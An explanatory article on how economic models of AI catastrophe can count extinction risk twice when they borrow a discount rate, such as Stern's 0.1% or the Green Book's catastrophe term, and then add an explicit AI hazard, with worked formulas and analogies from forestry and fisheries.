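# Double counting of extinction risk in the discount rates of AI catastrophe models

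## Why a probability of extinction appears in discount rates

Double counting of extinction risk is a possible error in economic models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such models weigh the faster growth that AI might bring against the chance that it ends humanity. Most also contain a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which the modeller reduces the weight of later outcomes. Nicholas Stern and other economists have defended a small positive rate by arguing that humanity may go extinct, for reasons policy cannot change, before later benefits arrive. A modeller who borrows such a rate and then adds an explicit risk of extinction from AI may count the same danger twice, depending on what the borrowed rate represents. Economists developed the arguments for such a rate in work on saving, and later on climate change, not on AI.

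### Discounting money and discounting welfare

"Discounting" can mean two things. Discounting money means weighing an extra dollar of consumption in 2100 against an extra dollar today, while discounting welfare means weighing a given amount of well-being in 2100 against the same amount today. Kian Mintz-Woo's *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (2021) calls discounting welfare "pure" and discounting money "impure". The two discount rates can differ greatly. If people in 2100 are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them, which is a reason to discount money but not welfare.

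The Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, connects the two rates:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare, for whatever reason. Curvature, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. (Many economists write δ for ρ and η for γ.) Mintz-Woo gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for ρ, 0.5 to 4 for γ, and 1% to 3% for g.

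Curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the good that one more dollar does; if γ is 2, doubling cuts it to a quarter. The economist John Quiggin gives an example for testing intuitions about γ in *Stern and his critics on discounting and climate change* (2007). Average world income was then about $7,000 a head, and the projections he was discussing put it near $100,000 by 2100. With γ at 1, and leaving ρ aside, giving up $70 today is worthwhile only if it brings people in 2100 at least $1,000, since each sum is 1% of average income at the time. If γ is above 1, welfare per year has an upper limit however much people consume, which matters a great deal when extinction is at stake.

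*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) sets out the standard framework, in which a benevolent planner multiplies welfare at each date by a discount factor and adds up the results. If the discount factor is exp(−ρt), consumption grows as exp(gt), and the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, then an extra unit at date t has a weight proportional to exp(−ρt) × exp(−γgt) = exp(−(ρ + γg)t).

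If ρ = 0.1%, γ = 1 and g = 2%, then r is 2.1%. After a century, people are 7.4 times as rich, so an extra dollar does 13.5% as much good as it does now. Pure time preference also multiplies the weight on the recipients' welfare by 0.905. Together these make the dollar worth about 12 cents, and almost all of the loss comes from growing wealth.

Quiggin found that some of Stern's critics, including the writer Bjørn Lomborg, had mistaken ρ, the discount rate for welfare, for r, the rate for money, and so thought that Stern barely discounted money. Quiggin points out that at Stern's r of 2.1%, a dollar a year for a million years is worth a little under $50 today. A steady flow of welfare discounted at ρ = 0.1%, by contrast, is worth 1,000 years of that flow (1 divided by 0.001). Estimates of how bad it would be to lose the whole future depend on the welfare rate, so small differences in ρ produce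 very large differences in the estimated loss.

### A constant hazard works as a discount rate

The Ramsey rule does not explain why ρ should be above zero. One possible reason is impatience, i, which gives later welfare less weight merely because it is later. Another is that humanity may go extinct before then, leaving nobody to have that welfare.

To model the second reason, an economist needs a hazard rate h, which is the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that humanity still exists at time t. If h is constant, S(t) falls by the same proportion every year, so S(t) = exp(−ht).

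Now suppose that the planner is wholly impartial between dates, with no impatience at all. Let T be the unknown date of extinction and u(c(t)) the welfare that consumption c yields at date t, on a scale where welfare after extinction is zero. The planner wants the highest expected total of welfare up to T:

E = ∫₀^∞ h exp(−hT) [ ∫₀^T u(c(t)) dt ] dT

 = ∫₀^∞ u(c(t)) [ ∫ₜ^∞ h exp(−hT) dT ] dt = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ht) u(c(t)) dt

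The first line takes each possible extinction date, adds up the welfare that comes before it, and weights the sum by the chance of that date. The second line adds up the same quantities in a different order, taking each date t and asking how likely humanity is to get that far. The inner integral is just the survival probability. What remains is the formula of a planner who discounts welfare at the rate h, even though nobody in the derivation cares less about later people. If the planner is impatient as well, the exponent becomes −(i + h)t, and so

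ρ = i + h

The integral is the value of the future, V: expected discounted welfare from now on, which is what extinction would destroy.

Two planners can write down the same model for different reasons. One assumes that humanity will never go extinct but cares 0.1% less about welfare for each year of delay. The other cares equally about welfare in every year but believes that extinction has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The figure ρ = 0.1% doesn't show which reason the planner had, so a later modeller can copy it without knowing why it was chosen.

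The derivation assumes that the hazard is constant and that the planner cannot change it. If the hazard varies over time, no single rate reproduces the survival curve.

### From Ramsey to the Stern Review

The exception for extinction predates the mathematical treatment of discounting. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in the 1907 edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, held that a utilitarian must care as much about posterity as about the living, except so far as the effects on posterity, and its very existence, are more uncertain. Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and built his main model without it. Because undiscounted welfare over an endless future can add up to infinity, he assumed a highest attainable level of welfare, which he named Bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it. Roy Harrod condemned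 impatience more harshly in *Towards a Dynamic Economics* (1948), calling it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

The algebra of uncertain survival came from the study of individuals. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), Menahem Yaari showed that a consumer's yearly chance of dying adds to their impatience, just as h adds to i above. He also showed that a fair annuity can cancel this extra discounting. The annuity pays surviving holders more than the market rate of interest, because those who die forfeit their capital, and the extra return equals the mortality rate. The consumer then plans as if there were no risk of death. Humanity as a whole cannot buy such an annuity because nobody outside it could sell one, so h remains in the species' discount rate.

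Quiggin compares society's risk of extinction to a person's risk of death. A typical person has about a 1% chance of dying each year, so it makes sense for that person to discount future welfare accordingly, and Quiggin argues that society faces a comparable risk from "nuclear annihilation, a killer meteor and so on". The same form of argument applies to society, but societies outlive their members, so the death rate of individuals gives a planner for all generations no reason to discount at 1%.

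Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal brought the idea into the economics of natural resources. *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974) studies an economy that lives off a finite stock, such as oil, until a substitute arrives at an unknown date. It shows that, under certain conditions, the chance of that arrival in effect adds to the discount rate. Their textbook *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979) applies similar reasoning to human survival, arguing that a planner who is not short-sighted may still discount future welfare because future generations may not exist.

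Stern used this reasoning to set a discount rate for damage centuries away in *The Stern Review* (2006), his report for the UK Treasury on the economics of climate change. His premise was that a future generation, if it exists, has the same claim on our concern as the present one. He therefore rejected impatience as a reason to discount that generation's welfare, which left only the chance that it won't exist. His stock example of what might prevent a generation from existing was a meteorite, and he also named nuclear war and a devastating outbreak of disease. All of these are exogenous hazards, meaning that the decision under study (here, how much to cut emissions) cannot change them. He included catastrophes that warming itself might cause in his estimate of climate damage instead.

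Stern treated the exogenous hazard as constant, which gives the exponential formula derived above, and chose its size by considering the chance of survival that each candidate rate implies. At 1.5% a year, humanity would have a 78% chance of being extinct within a century, which he found implausible. He settled on 0.1%, which still implies a chance of nearly 10%. Stern remarked that even this risk seemed high, because it would be remarkable for the species to have lasted so long if the same risk had applied throughout the past. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began. Quiggin puts Stern's resulting money rate between 1.6% and 2.1%, with γ at 1 and growth between 1.5% and 2%.

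The Review presents the extinction argument as practical reasoning. Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Stern gave it an axiomatic foundation in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting* (2020). They start from the original position, a thought experiment in which someone chooses between societies without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being each. With a finite population, this leads to adding up everyone's welfare with equal weights. This method fails with an endless succession of generations, because nobody can have an equal, positive chance of being each of infinitely many people. They therefore introduce an exogenous random process of extinction and require equal chances conditional on a person's generation coming into existence. The chooser then maximises total welfare with each generation weighted by its probability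 of existing, which is Stern's formula.

The result holds only if survival probabilities fall fast enough for the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite. With a constant hazard and a steadily growing population, the hazard must exceed the growth rate. At Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year, permanent population growth of 0.2% a year would break the condition. The theorem also assumes that each person's welfare has an upper and a lower limit. The logarithmic function that corresponds to γ = 1, Stern's choice in 2006, has neither unless consumption stays within bounds. The axioms therefore support weighting generations by their chance of existing, but they do not determine the size of h, which is a question of fact.

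### The catastrophe term in the Green Book

The department that commissioned Stern's work uses a much larger number in its own appraisals. The Green Book is the UK government's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplement of February 2026, splits ρ in two just as the algebra suggests. It allots 0.5% to impatience and 1.0% to "catastrophic risk", for which the Treasury writes L. With curvature of 1.0 and growth of 2.0%, the total is

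0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The Treasury treats welfare differently from money, discounting effects on health and life at only 1.5%. It leaves out the growth term because it reasons that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. For projects that reach beyond 50 years, it also asks officials to repeat the calculation without the impatience term, a practice it traces to Stern. The repeated calculation keeps the catastrophe term and uses a rate of 3.0% for the first 30 years.

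The Treasury uses L to cover risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters unconnected with the project, plus a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. L is therefore broader than an extinction hazard, which at 1% a year would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving a century.

The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom criticised this looseness in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury. They found that L includes existential risk, individual mortality risk and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it purely as a premium for the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. They would leave individual mortality out of the calibration and account for obsolescence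 when estimating a project's benefits.

Freeman and Groom subtract a term for disasters from the discount rate, whereas Stern adds one. Their risk-free rate is 0.5% for impatience, plus 1.25 × 1.5% for growth, minus 0.5% for rare disasters. This comes to 1.875%, which they round to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign practice. The two adjustments are consistent because they concern different events. A deep depression or a war leaves survivors who are poorer than we are, and an extra pound does poor people more good, so the prospect of such an event is a reason to set more aside for the future, and therefore to discount less. Extinction leaves nobody to benefit from the extra pound, which is a reason to discount more. A model that treats both as "catastrophe" mixes these opposite effects. For projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness,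 Freeman and Groom go further and recommend a total rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

The government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026), the total that Freeman and Groom proposed. The Treasury published its formal response on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The formula that Freeman and Groom recommend has no term for the chance of human extinction. The Green Book's 1% is therefore poor evidence about extinction, even though it plays the same algebraic role as Stern's 0.1%.

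### Is 0.1% too high or too low?

The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers Stern's figure at least ten times too high, which would put the hazard at 0.01% a year or less. The table illustrates what each rate would imply if it consisted entirely of a constant extinction hazard.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Survival over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
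| 0.01% | Ng's upper limit | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.1% | Stern's choice | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1.0% | The Green Book's L, read literally | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1.5% | Rate that Stern rejected | 86.1% | 22.3% | 1 in 3.3 million |

Humanity's long survival supports Ng. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Stern's rate of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, would be indefensible if the meteorite were the only danger.

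But the record covers only natural causes. Of Stern's three examples, nuclear war is entirely a product of human action, and disease is too if someone engineers it. Humanity has lived with such dangers for less than a century, which is too short a time for survival to prove much. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.18% a year. His category is wider than extinction because it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The largest risk in his estimate, at 1 in 10, is AI, which is missing from Stern's list. The estimate is a personal judgement that no data can confirm, but it shows that someone can take the natural record fully into account and still arrive at a number above Stern's.

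Another reply to Ng is to count events other than extinction. Stern allowed that disasters that kill a large part of humanity might count too, and Quiggin thinks it is enough that "all bets are off" for calculations about the future. This broader definition makes 0.1% easier to reach. But if a disaster leaves survivors, the reasoning behind Freeman and Groom's deduction applies to them, and counting the disaster in h as though it ended all welfare overstates the case for discounting.

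The exact value of h mattered less in the climate debate than one might expect, because an overestimate worked against Stern's conclusion. A lower h would have reduced the discount rate, which would have given more weight to distant damage and strengthened the case for cutting emissions.

In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), Mintz-Woo objects that Stern's reasoning implies a higher discount rate than the probability of human extinction alone. He argues that extinction is only one of the outside events that can stop an action from delivering its intended benefit. A sea wall yields nothing if the sea destroys the city behind it or if the inhabitants move away for other reasons. If the first possibility justifies a discount, so does the second. He proposes discounting future welfare for outcomes that a model leaves out. The resulting rates would usually still be lower than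 those economists infer from people's behaviour.

Stern partly anticipated this point in the Review, where he granted that individual projects can fail for many reasons and that appraising a single project might call for a higher rate, citing the Green Book as an example. Freeman and Groom would account for such failures when estimating benefits. They observe that any adjustment to the discount rate can be replaced by an adjustment to expected benefits that gives the same present value. Analysts can therefore make the adjustment wherever it is more convenient, as long as they don't make it in both places.

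The objection holds for the benefits of a particular action, but not for the value of the future as a whole. If the inhabitants of the city move away, the sea wall becomes useless, but their welfare continues elsewhere. Suppose the wall has a 1% chance each year of becoming useless in this way, and humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction. A planner without impatience should discount the wall's benefits at 1.1%, which makes a steady yearly benefit worth about 91 times its annual amount. The same planner should discount human welfare in general at 0.1%, which makes a steady level of welfare worth 1,000 times its annual amount. Using 1.1% to calculate the loss from extinction would therefore understate it by a factor of eleven.

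## When the same hazard is counted twice and when it is not

The formula ρ = i + h puts every cause of extinction into one number. A model of AI has to take that number apart, because it usually gives one of the causes a term of its own. Let b be the background hazard, from every source other than AI, and let a be the AI hazard that the model states explicitly. A modeller who borrows ρ from elsewhere may borrow some AI hazard along with it, and k stands for that amount. Then

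ρ = i + b + k

The explicit AI term multiplies welfare at date t by a further survival probability, exp(−at). Rates in exponents add, so the model really discounts welfare at

ρ + a = i + b + a + k

The effective discount rate should be R = i + b + a, which counts each hazard once. The excess, k, is the total amount of double counting.

A formula can therefore include both a discount rate and a survival probability without error. If k, the allowance for AI extinction risk in the discount rate, is zero, the two cover different things and both belong in the formula. Including k is also not an error in a model with no explicit AI term, because without k the model would ignore the danger from AI. The same reasoning applies if the explicit term is a single chance of extinction when AI is switched on instead of a yearly hazard.

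The right correction is to subtract k, not a, from ρ. The values of k and a can differ widely because they often come from different people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is a hazard of 1.05% a year. If a modeller uses that figure for a and subtracts it from Stern's ρ of 0.1%, the discount rate becomes −0.95%, which would make welfare count for more the later it arrives. Because Stern's entire rate is 0.1%, that is the most AI hazard anyone could subtract from it.

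### A rate borrowed from climate economics

Mintz-Woo states a similar condition in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*. He allows a modeller to discount for an event only if the model leaves the event out and the future after it would be worth the same whichever policy people had chosen. If the model already includes the event, he warns, "there could be double-counting". He saw no such problem in the climate models of the time. AI was one of the dangers outside those models, so a climate economist could properly allow for it in ρ. When someone copies the same ρ into a model with an explicit AI risk, the AI part of ρ counts that risk a second time.

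Mintz-Woo's sample rate for climate policy is 0.12% a year. He takes 0.1% from Stern for extinction by anything other than climate change. He adds 0.01% for the chance that humanity leaves Earth for other planets, and another 0.01% for the chance that people stay but live beyond the reach of climate policy, for instance in sealed habitats.

A catastrophe model needs a discount rate that covers every hazard except the one it models. Using the climate model's 0.12% in an AI model may therefore count AI twice and leave out climate change. The omission is small if Ord is right that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or 0.001% a year. The two smaller items are a bigger problem, since they make up a sixth of the rate and cover futures in which people survive.

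### What ρ may already contain

If ρ covers only asteroid strikes and the model adds a risk from AI, nothing overlaps, so k is zero and the two rates simply add. Stern's 0.1% in 2006 did not overlap with AI risk either, since AI was not among his examples.

Disease, which was among them, has since become harder to classify. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord points out that language models could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer a pathogen. An extinction caused by a virus belongs in a if it would not have happened without advanced AI. A recent forecast of pandemic risk may already include the risk from such help, and if so, it can't go into b unchanged.

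A ρ taken from an estimate of extinction from all causes overlaps in part. Ord has proposed a rate of this kind. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on how to weigh the far future, he would discount only at a "catastrophe rate" that adds up all natural and human-made risks. His 2020 estimates for the next hundred years, 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from AI, are now dated but serve to illustrate the overlap. As constant hazards, these are:

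All causes: −ln(1 − 1/6) ÷ 100 = 0.182% a year

AI alone: −ln(1 − 1/10) ÷ 100 = 0.105% a year

AI makes up 58% of the all-cause rate. A modeller without impatience who sets ρ at 0.182% and then adds an explicit AI hazard of 0.105% counts AI twice and discounts at 0.288%. The correct total is 0.182%, with ρ reduced to 0.077% to cover only the other hazards. That 0.077% is not far below Stern's 0.1%, so someone who accepts Ord's numbers could keep roughly Stern's rate as a background hazard and add the full AI hazard.

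The 58% is much less certain than it looks. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. With the other risks unchanged, AI's share would be 31% if the chance from AI were 1 in 30, and 82% if it were 3 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), MichaelA doubts that anyone can know even the order of magnitude of most such risks. MichaelA also finds it unclear whether the 1 in 10 covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or might also include people who misuse AI and AI that upsets the nuclear balance. A modeller who subtracts the AI figure from Ord's total needs an explicit AI term that covers the same events.

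Newer forecasts also attribute a large share of the total risk to AI, but that share depends on how fast the technology advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts between May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In a scenario where AI progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The report also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert separately. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant.

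Some of the experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. The two groups disagree partly about which risks belong in a and which in b, and better data on the dangers would not settle that. The shares also refer to the risk of mass death, and AI's share of extinction risk could be quite different.

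Forecasters in a 2022 tournament estimated the probability of extinction itself. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave it a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave it 1%. Over 78 years, these correspond to constant annual hazards of about 0.08%, close to Stern's figure, and 0.013%, close to Ng's upper limit. The experts' figure covers all causes of extinction, including AI, so a modeller who cites it in defence of ρ = 0.1%, as someone might well do today, includes AI risk in a rate whose original justification left it out.

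If ρ is pure impatience, it contains no hazard to subtract. A modeller who uses only the UK Treasury's 0.5% for impatience can therefore add the AI hazard in full, and should add a background hazard too. A modeller who uses the Treasury's 1.5% rate for health has already included its catastrophe term. Nobody has specified how much of that term is extinction risk, let alone extinction risk from AI, so k could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

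Economists also infer discount rates from what people do, and these rates are much higher. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33% a year on average, and macroeconomic models that use about 5%. Fear of extinction can explain very little of these rates, because even a 5% annual risk of extinction would give humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting a century.

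Growiec and Prettner stress that people's impatience depends on the hazards they believe in, whatever the true hazards are. In a rate inferred from behaviour, k is therefore the AI hazard that people believed in at the time. For older data it must be close to zero. The studies that Growiec and Prettner cite for the 5% date from 1995 and 2007, and Axios reported that millions of people discovered only in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. Economists who measure discount rates from now on may pick up some of that fear, but they could not tell how much without asking the same people what they expect.

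### How large the error is

The size of the error is easiest to see if welfare is constant at u per year, so the value of the future, V, is u divided by the effective discount rate. In the illustrations below, the background hazard is zero and ρ already contains the whole AI hazard, so k = a. The last column shows the opposite mistake, in which ρ is pure impatience but the modeller subtracts the AI hazard from it anyway. The subtraction cancels the explicit hazard term, so the hazard drops out of the model.

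| Impatience | AI hazard | V, hazard counted once | V, counted twice | V, hazard cancelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,000u | 500u | no finite value |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90.9u | 83.3u | 100u |
| 1% | 1% | 50u | 33.3u | 100u |

Double counting reduces V by a fraction k ÷ (R + k), where R is the correct rate. Counting an AI hazard of 0.1% twice therefore halves V for a planner without impatience but lowers it by only 8% for one whose impatience is 1%. The error is proportionally largest for modellers who follow Stern in rejecting impatience. The loss can't exceed one half as long as k is no larger than a. In the example with Ord's estimates, double counting reduces V from the correct 548u to 348u, a loss of 37%.

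Subtracting a hazard that was never in ρ can distort V more than double counting does. In the last row, double counting understates V by a third, while the needless subtraction doubles it. So it is not cautious to subtract the AI hazard whenever the origin of ρ is unclear. A modeller who can't find out what ρ contains would do better to report V both with k at zero and with k at its highest plausible value.

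Growth in welfare makes the error larger. If welfare rises by 0.5% a year, we subtract 0.5% from the discount rate in the formula for V. In the last row, V would then be 66.7u with the hazard counted once and 40u with it counted twice, so the loss in V rises from 33% to 40%.

### Which catastrophes end all welfare

The derivation of ρ = i + h sets welfare after the event to zero, permanently and for everyone. Extinction fits that assumption if the model counts only human welfare. Several other things that people call extinction risk, or include in a discount rate alongside it, do not fit.

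In Growiec and Prettner's model, everyone faces the same yearly chance of dying, d, on top of a yearly chance of human extinction, h. A wholly selfish person gives next year's welfare a weight of (1 − h)(1 − d), and it makes no difference to that person whether they die alone or with everyone else. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare also counts the people who are born. If n is the yearly birth rate, the weight becomes (1 − h)(1 − d)(1 + n). When births replace deaths, the last two factors multiply to 1, leaving a weight of 1 − h.

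If the yearly death rate is 1.25%, which corresponds to an average life of 80 years, and the yearly extinction hazard is 0.1%, a selfish person discounts at about 1.35% and values a steady flow of welfare at 74 years' worth. A planner for all generations discounts at 0.1% and values the same flow at 1,000 years' worth. People fall somewhere between, because most care about their descendants, though often less than about themselves. A rate inferred from their behaviour probably includes part of their own mortality risk, which the planner should take out.

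Collapse is harder to separate from extinction, because the same event might cause either. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay that defends concern for the far future, argues that only true extinction justifies this kind of discounting. A nuclear war might kill most people, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone, and the survivors' descendants could live on for a very long time. Ord knows of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow. If he is right, nuclear war, one of Stern's three examples, hardly belongs in Stern's extinction term.

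In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. That 9% is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.12% a year, so Stern's 0.1% is close to the superforecasters' annual rate for catastrophe and about eight times their rate for extinction.

Collapse also fails Mintz-Woo's condition that the future after the event must be worth the same whichever policy people chose. His example is a plague unconnected with climate change. A climate model leaves the plague out, but earlier climate policy affects the size of the population and therefore how many people the plague can kill. Similarly, how well people live after a collapse depends on what earlier generations saved, built and taught.

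People might also survive an AI catastrophe but permanently lose control of their future. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects such a loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better ways to align it, and Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die". That wording allows for a future in which many people live. Public estimates seldom separate loss of control from extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who state a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a median of 5% for "something like human extinction". The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) presents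 Ord's figure as a chance of extinction, although his category also includes an unrecoverable dystopia.

A modeller can represent a permanent loss of control by letting welfare fall to some fraction f of its former level instead of to zero. If the event has a constant hazard h, impatience is i, and nothing else threatens the future, then

V = u × [f ÷ i + (1 − f) ÷ (i + h)]

With f at zero, this is the formula for extinction. For example, with impatience of 1% and no hazard, V would be 100u. A 0.1% hazard of extinction lowers it to 90.9u, while a 0.1% hazard of a loss of control that halves welfare lowers it to 95.5u, so a model that treats the second event as extinction doubles the loss. If life under AI control were so bad that f was −0.5, V would fall to 86.4u. A survival probability can't represent that case because it can't give later welfare a negative weight.

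## Hazards that a decision can change do not behave like a discount rate

Stern could turn the chance of extinction into a discount rate because climate policy does not affect the risks he counted, such as a meteorite strike. Humanity's survival probability S(t) is then the same under every climate policy, so the planner can weight each date by S(t) before comparing the policies. Decisions about advanced AI can change S(t). Building more capable systems sooner may make people richer in 2060, but it may also make it less likely that anyone is alive then. The AI hazard is endogenous to such a decision, meaning that the choice changes it, so Stern's method no longer works. Stern himself observed this limit by keeping catastrophes caused by warming out of his discount rate.

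### The cost that a discount rate leaves out

With steady welfare of u per year, the value of the future is V = u ÷ (i + h). Multiplying both sides by i + h and moving one term gives

iV = u − hV

Here hV is a yearly cost: the chance of extinction this year times everything that extinction would destroy. If h is fixed, the planner can move hV back to the left, where h joins i and looks like extra impatience. Now suppose that welfare and the hazard both depend on a choice x, such as how fast to develop AI. The planner wants the x that makes u(x) ÷ (i + h(x)) as large as possible, and at that point

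u′(x) = h′(x) × V

The left side is the extra yearly welfare from a little more x, and the right side is the added hazard times V. If x does not affect the hazard, h′(x) is zero, so the right side is zero at any discount rate.

For example, suppose impatience is 1% and the hazard is 0.1%, so that V is 90.9u. Faster AI development would raise welfare by 5% in every year but double the hazard to 0.2%. That would lower V to 87.5u, so the planner should refuse. A planner who puts the hazard in the discount rate applies the same rate to both options and always accepts, since 5% more welfare every year is better at any rate. To justify the extra 0.1 percentage points of hazard, annual welfare would have to rise by 0.1% of 90.9u, which is 9.1% of u. Without impatience, V would start at 1,000u and welfare would have to double.

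When the hazard is endogenous, the ranking of options also depends on how good it is to be alive at all. Suppose we add the same amount to welfare in every year before extinction. If the hazard is fixed, V rises equally for every option and the ranking stays the same, which is why economists who study saving can ignore the absolute level of welfare. If the options carry different hazards, V rises more for the safer ones, because people are more likely to be alive to benefit.

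Double counting is especially damaging when a decision can change the hazard, because the copy of the hazard in ρ stays there whatever the planner does. Suppose impatience and the AI hazard are each 1%, and ρ includes both. Making AI completely safe would raise V from 50u to 100u, but in the model V rises only from 33.3u to 50u, because ρ still includes the hazard. The modeller therefore puts the benefit at 16.7u, a third of its true size.

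### Forests, fisheries and pollution

Environmental economists encountered this difference long before anyone modelled AI. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) studied catastrophes that cut a society's consumption to zero, either temporarily, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant, or permanently, as with using up a resource that has no substitute. The permanent ones in effect shorten the planning horizon. In her model, nobody knows how much pollution or depletion will trigger a catastrophe, but more of it makes one more likely.

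William Reed showed in 1984 that the risk of fire gives a forest owner a reason to cut timber sooner, because trees left standing may burn. Reed and Apaloo (1989), in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing and commercial thinning*, considered both thinning that affects the fire hazard and thinning that does not. Thinning means felling some trees early to give the others room. If it has no effect on the hazard, the owner can add the hazard to the discount rate and then plan as though fires never happened. But if the hazard rises whenever thinning is under way, the best plan is generally to thin as fast as possible for a while, stop, and start again later, because working in bursts shortens the time that the forest spends at higher risk.

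Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, let the risk of an irreversible catastrophe depend on how much pollution has built up. More pollution can raise the risk but never lower it. The planner therefore has a reason to consume and pollute more now, because sacrifices for a future that may never come are worth less, and a reason to pollute less, because that makes the future more likely to come.

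The two effects can be read directly from the fishery model of Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*. Let s be the stock of fish, G(s) its natural growth per year, and r the discount rate on money. Without any danger, the manager leaves fish in the sea up to the point where one more fish would add only r fish a year:

No hazard: G′(s) = r

If the whole stock may collapse, with a hazard h that the manager cannot change, h simply joins the discount rate:

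Fixed hazard: G′(s) = r + h

If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, there is one more term:

Hazard that depends on the stock: G′(s) = r + h(s) + h′(s) × G(s) ÷ (r + h(s))

G(s) is also the catch the manager can take every year without shrinking the stock, so G(s) ÷ (r + h(s)) is the value of the fishery, counted in fish. The last term is therefore the change in hazard multiplied by V, as in the derivation above. It is negative because more fish mean less danger, and it gives the manager a reason to keep a larger stock.

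The table shows this for an imaginary fishery with a discount rate of 5% and growth of s × (1 − s), where s is the stock as a fraction of the most the sea can hold. All three hazards are 5% when the stock is at half its maximum.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Best stock, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| 5%, whatever the stock | 45.0% |
| From 5.5% with no fish to 4.5% with a full stock | 46.2% |
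| From 10% with no fish to zero with a full stock | 58.7% |

A fixed hazard of collapse leads a fishery manager to fish harder than if there were no danger. If the hazard responds only slightly to the fish stock, the manager still keeps fewer fish than in a safe fishery, but if it responds strongly, the manager keeps more. Polasky and his co-authors therefore call the overall effect of an endogenous risk of collapse ambiguous.

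They also studied a milder event, in which the fish survive but grow more slowly from then on. A fixed hazard of this event does not change the best stock to keep beforehand, because the manager can still sell the surplus afterwards at the same price. If a larger stock lowers the hazard, the manager always keeps more fish. So even a fixed hazard works like a discount rate only if the event destroys what people have saved.

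de Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, found an even sharper contrast. If the feared event makes every unit of pollution more harmful, a fixed hazard calls for less pollution from the start, since today's emissions may do more damage later. As that possible damage grows without limit, the best level of pollution falls to zero. But if the event is "doomsday", after which nothing has any value, a fixed hazard calls for more pollution than in a world without risk, because nobody may be left to suffer from it. Freeman and Groom's deduction for disasters and Stern's addition for extinction differ in the same way, depending on whether there are survivors.

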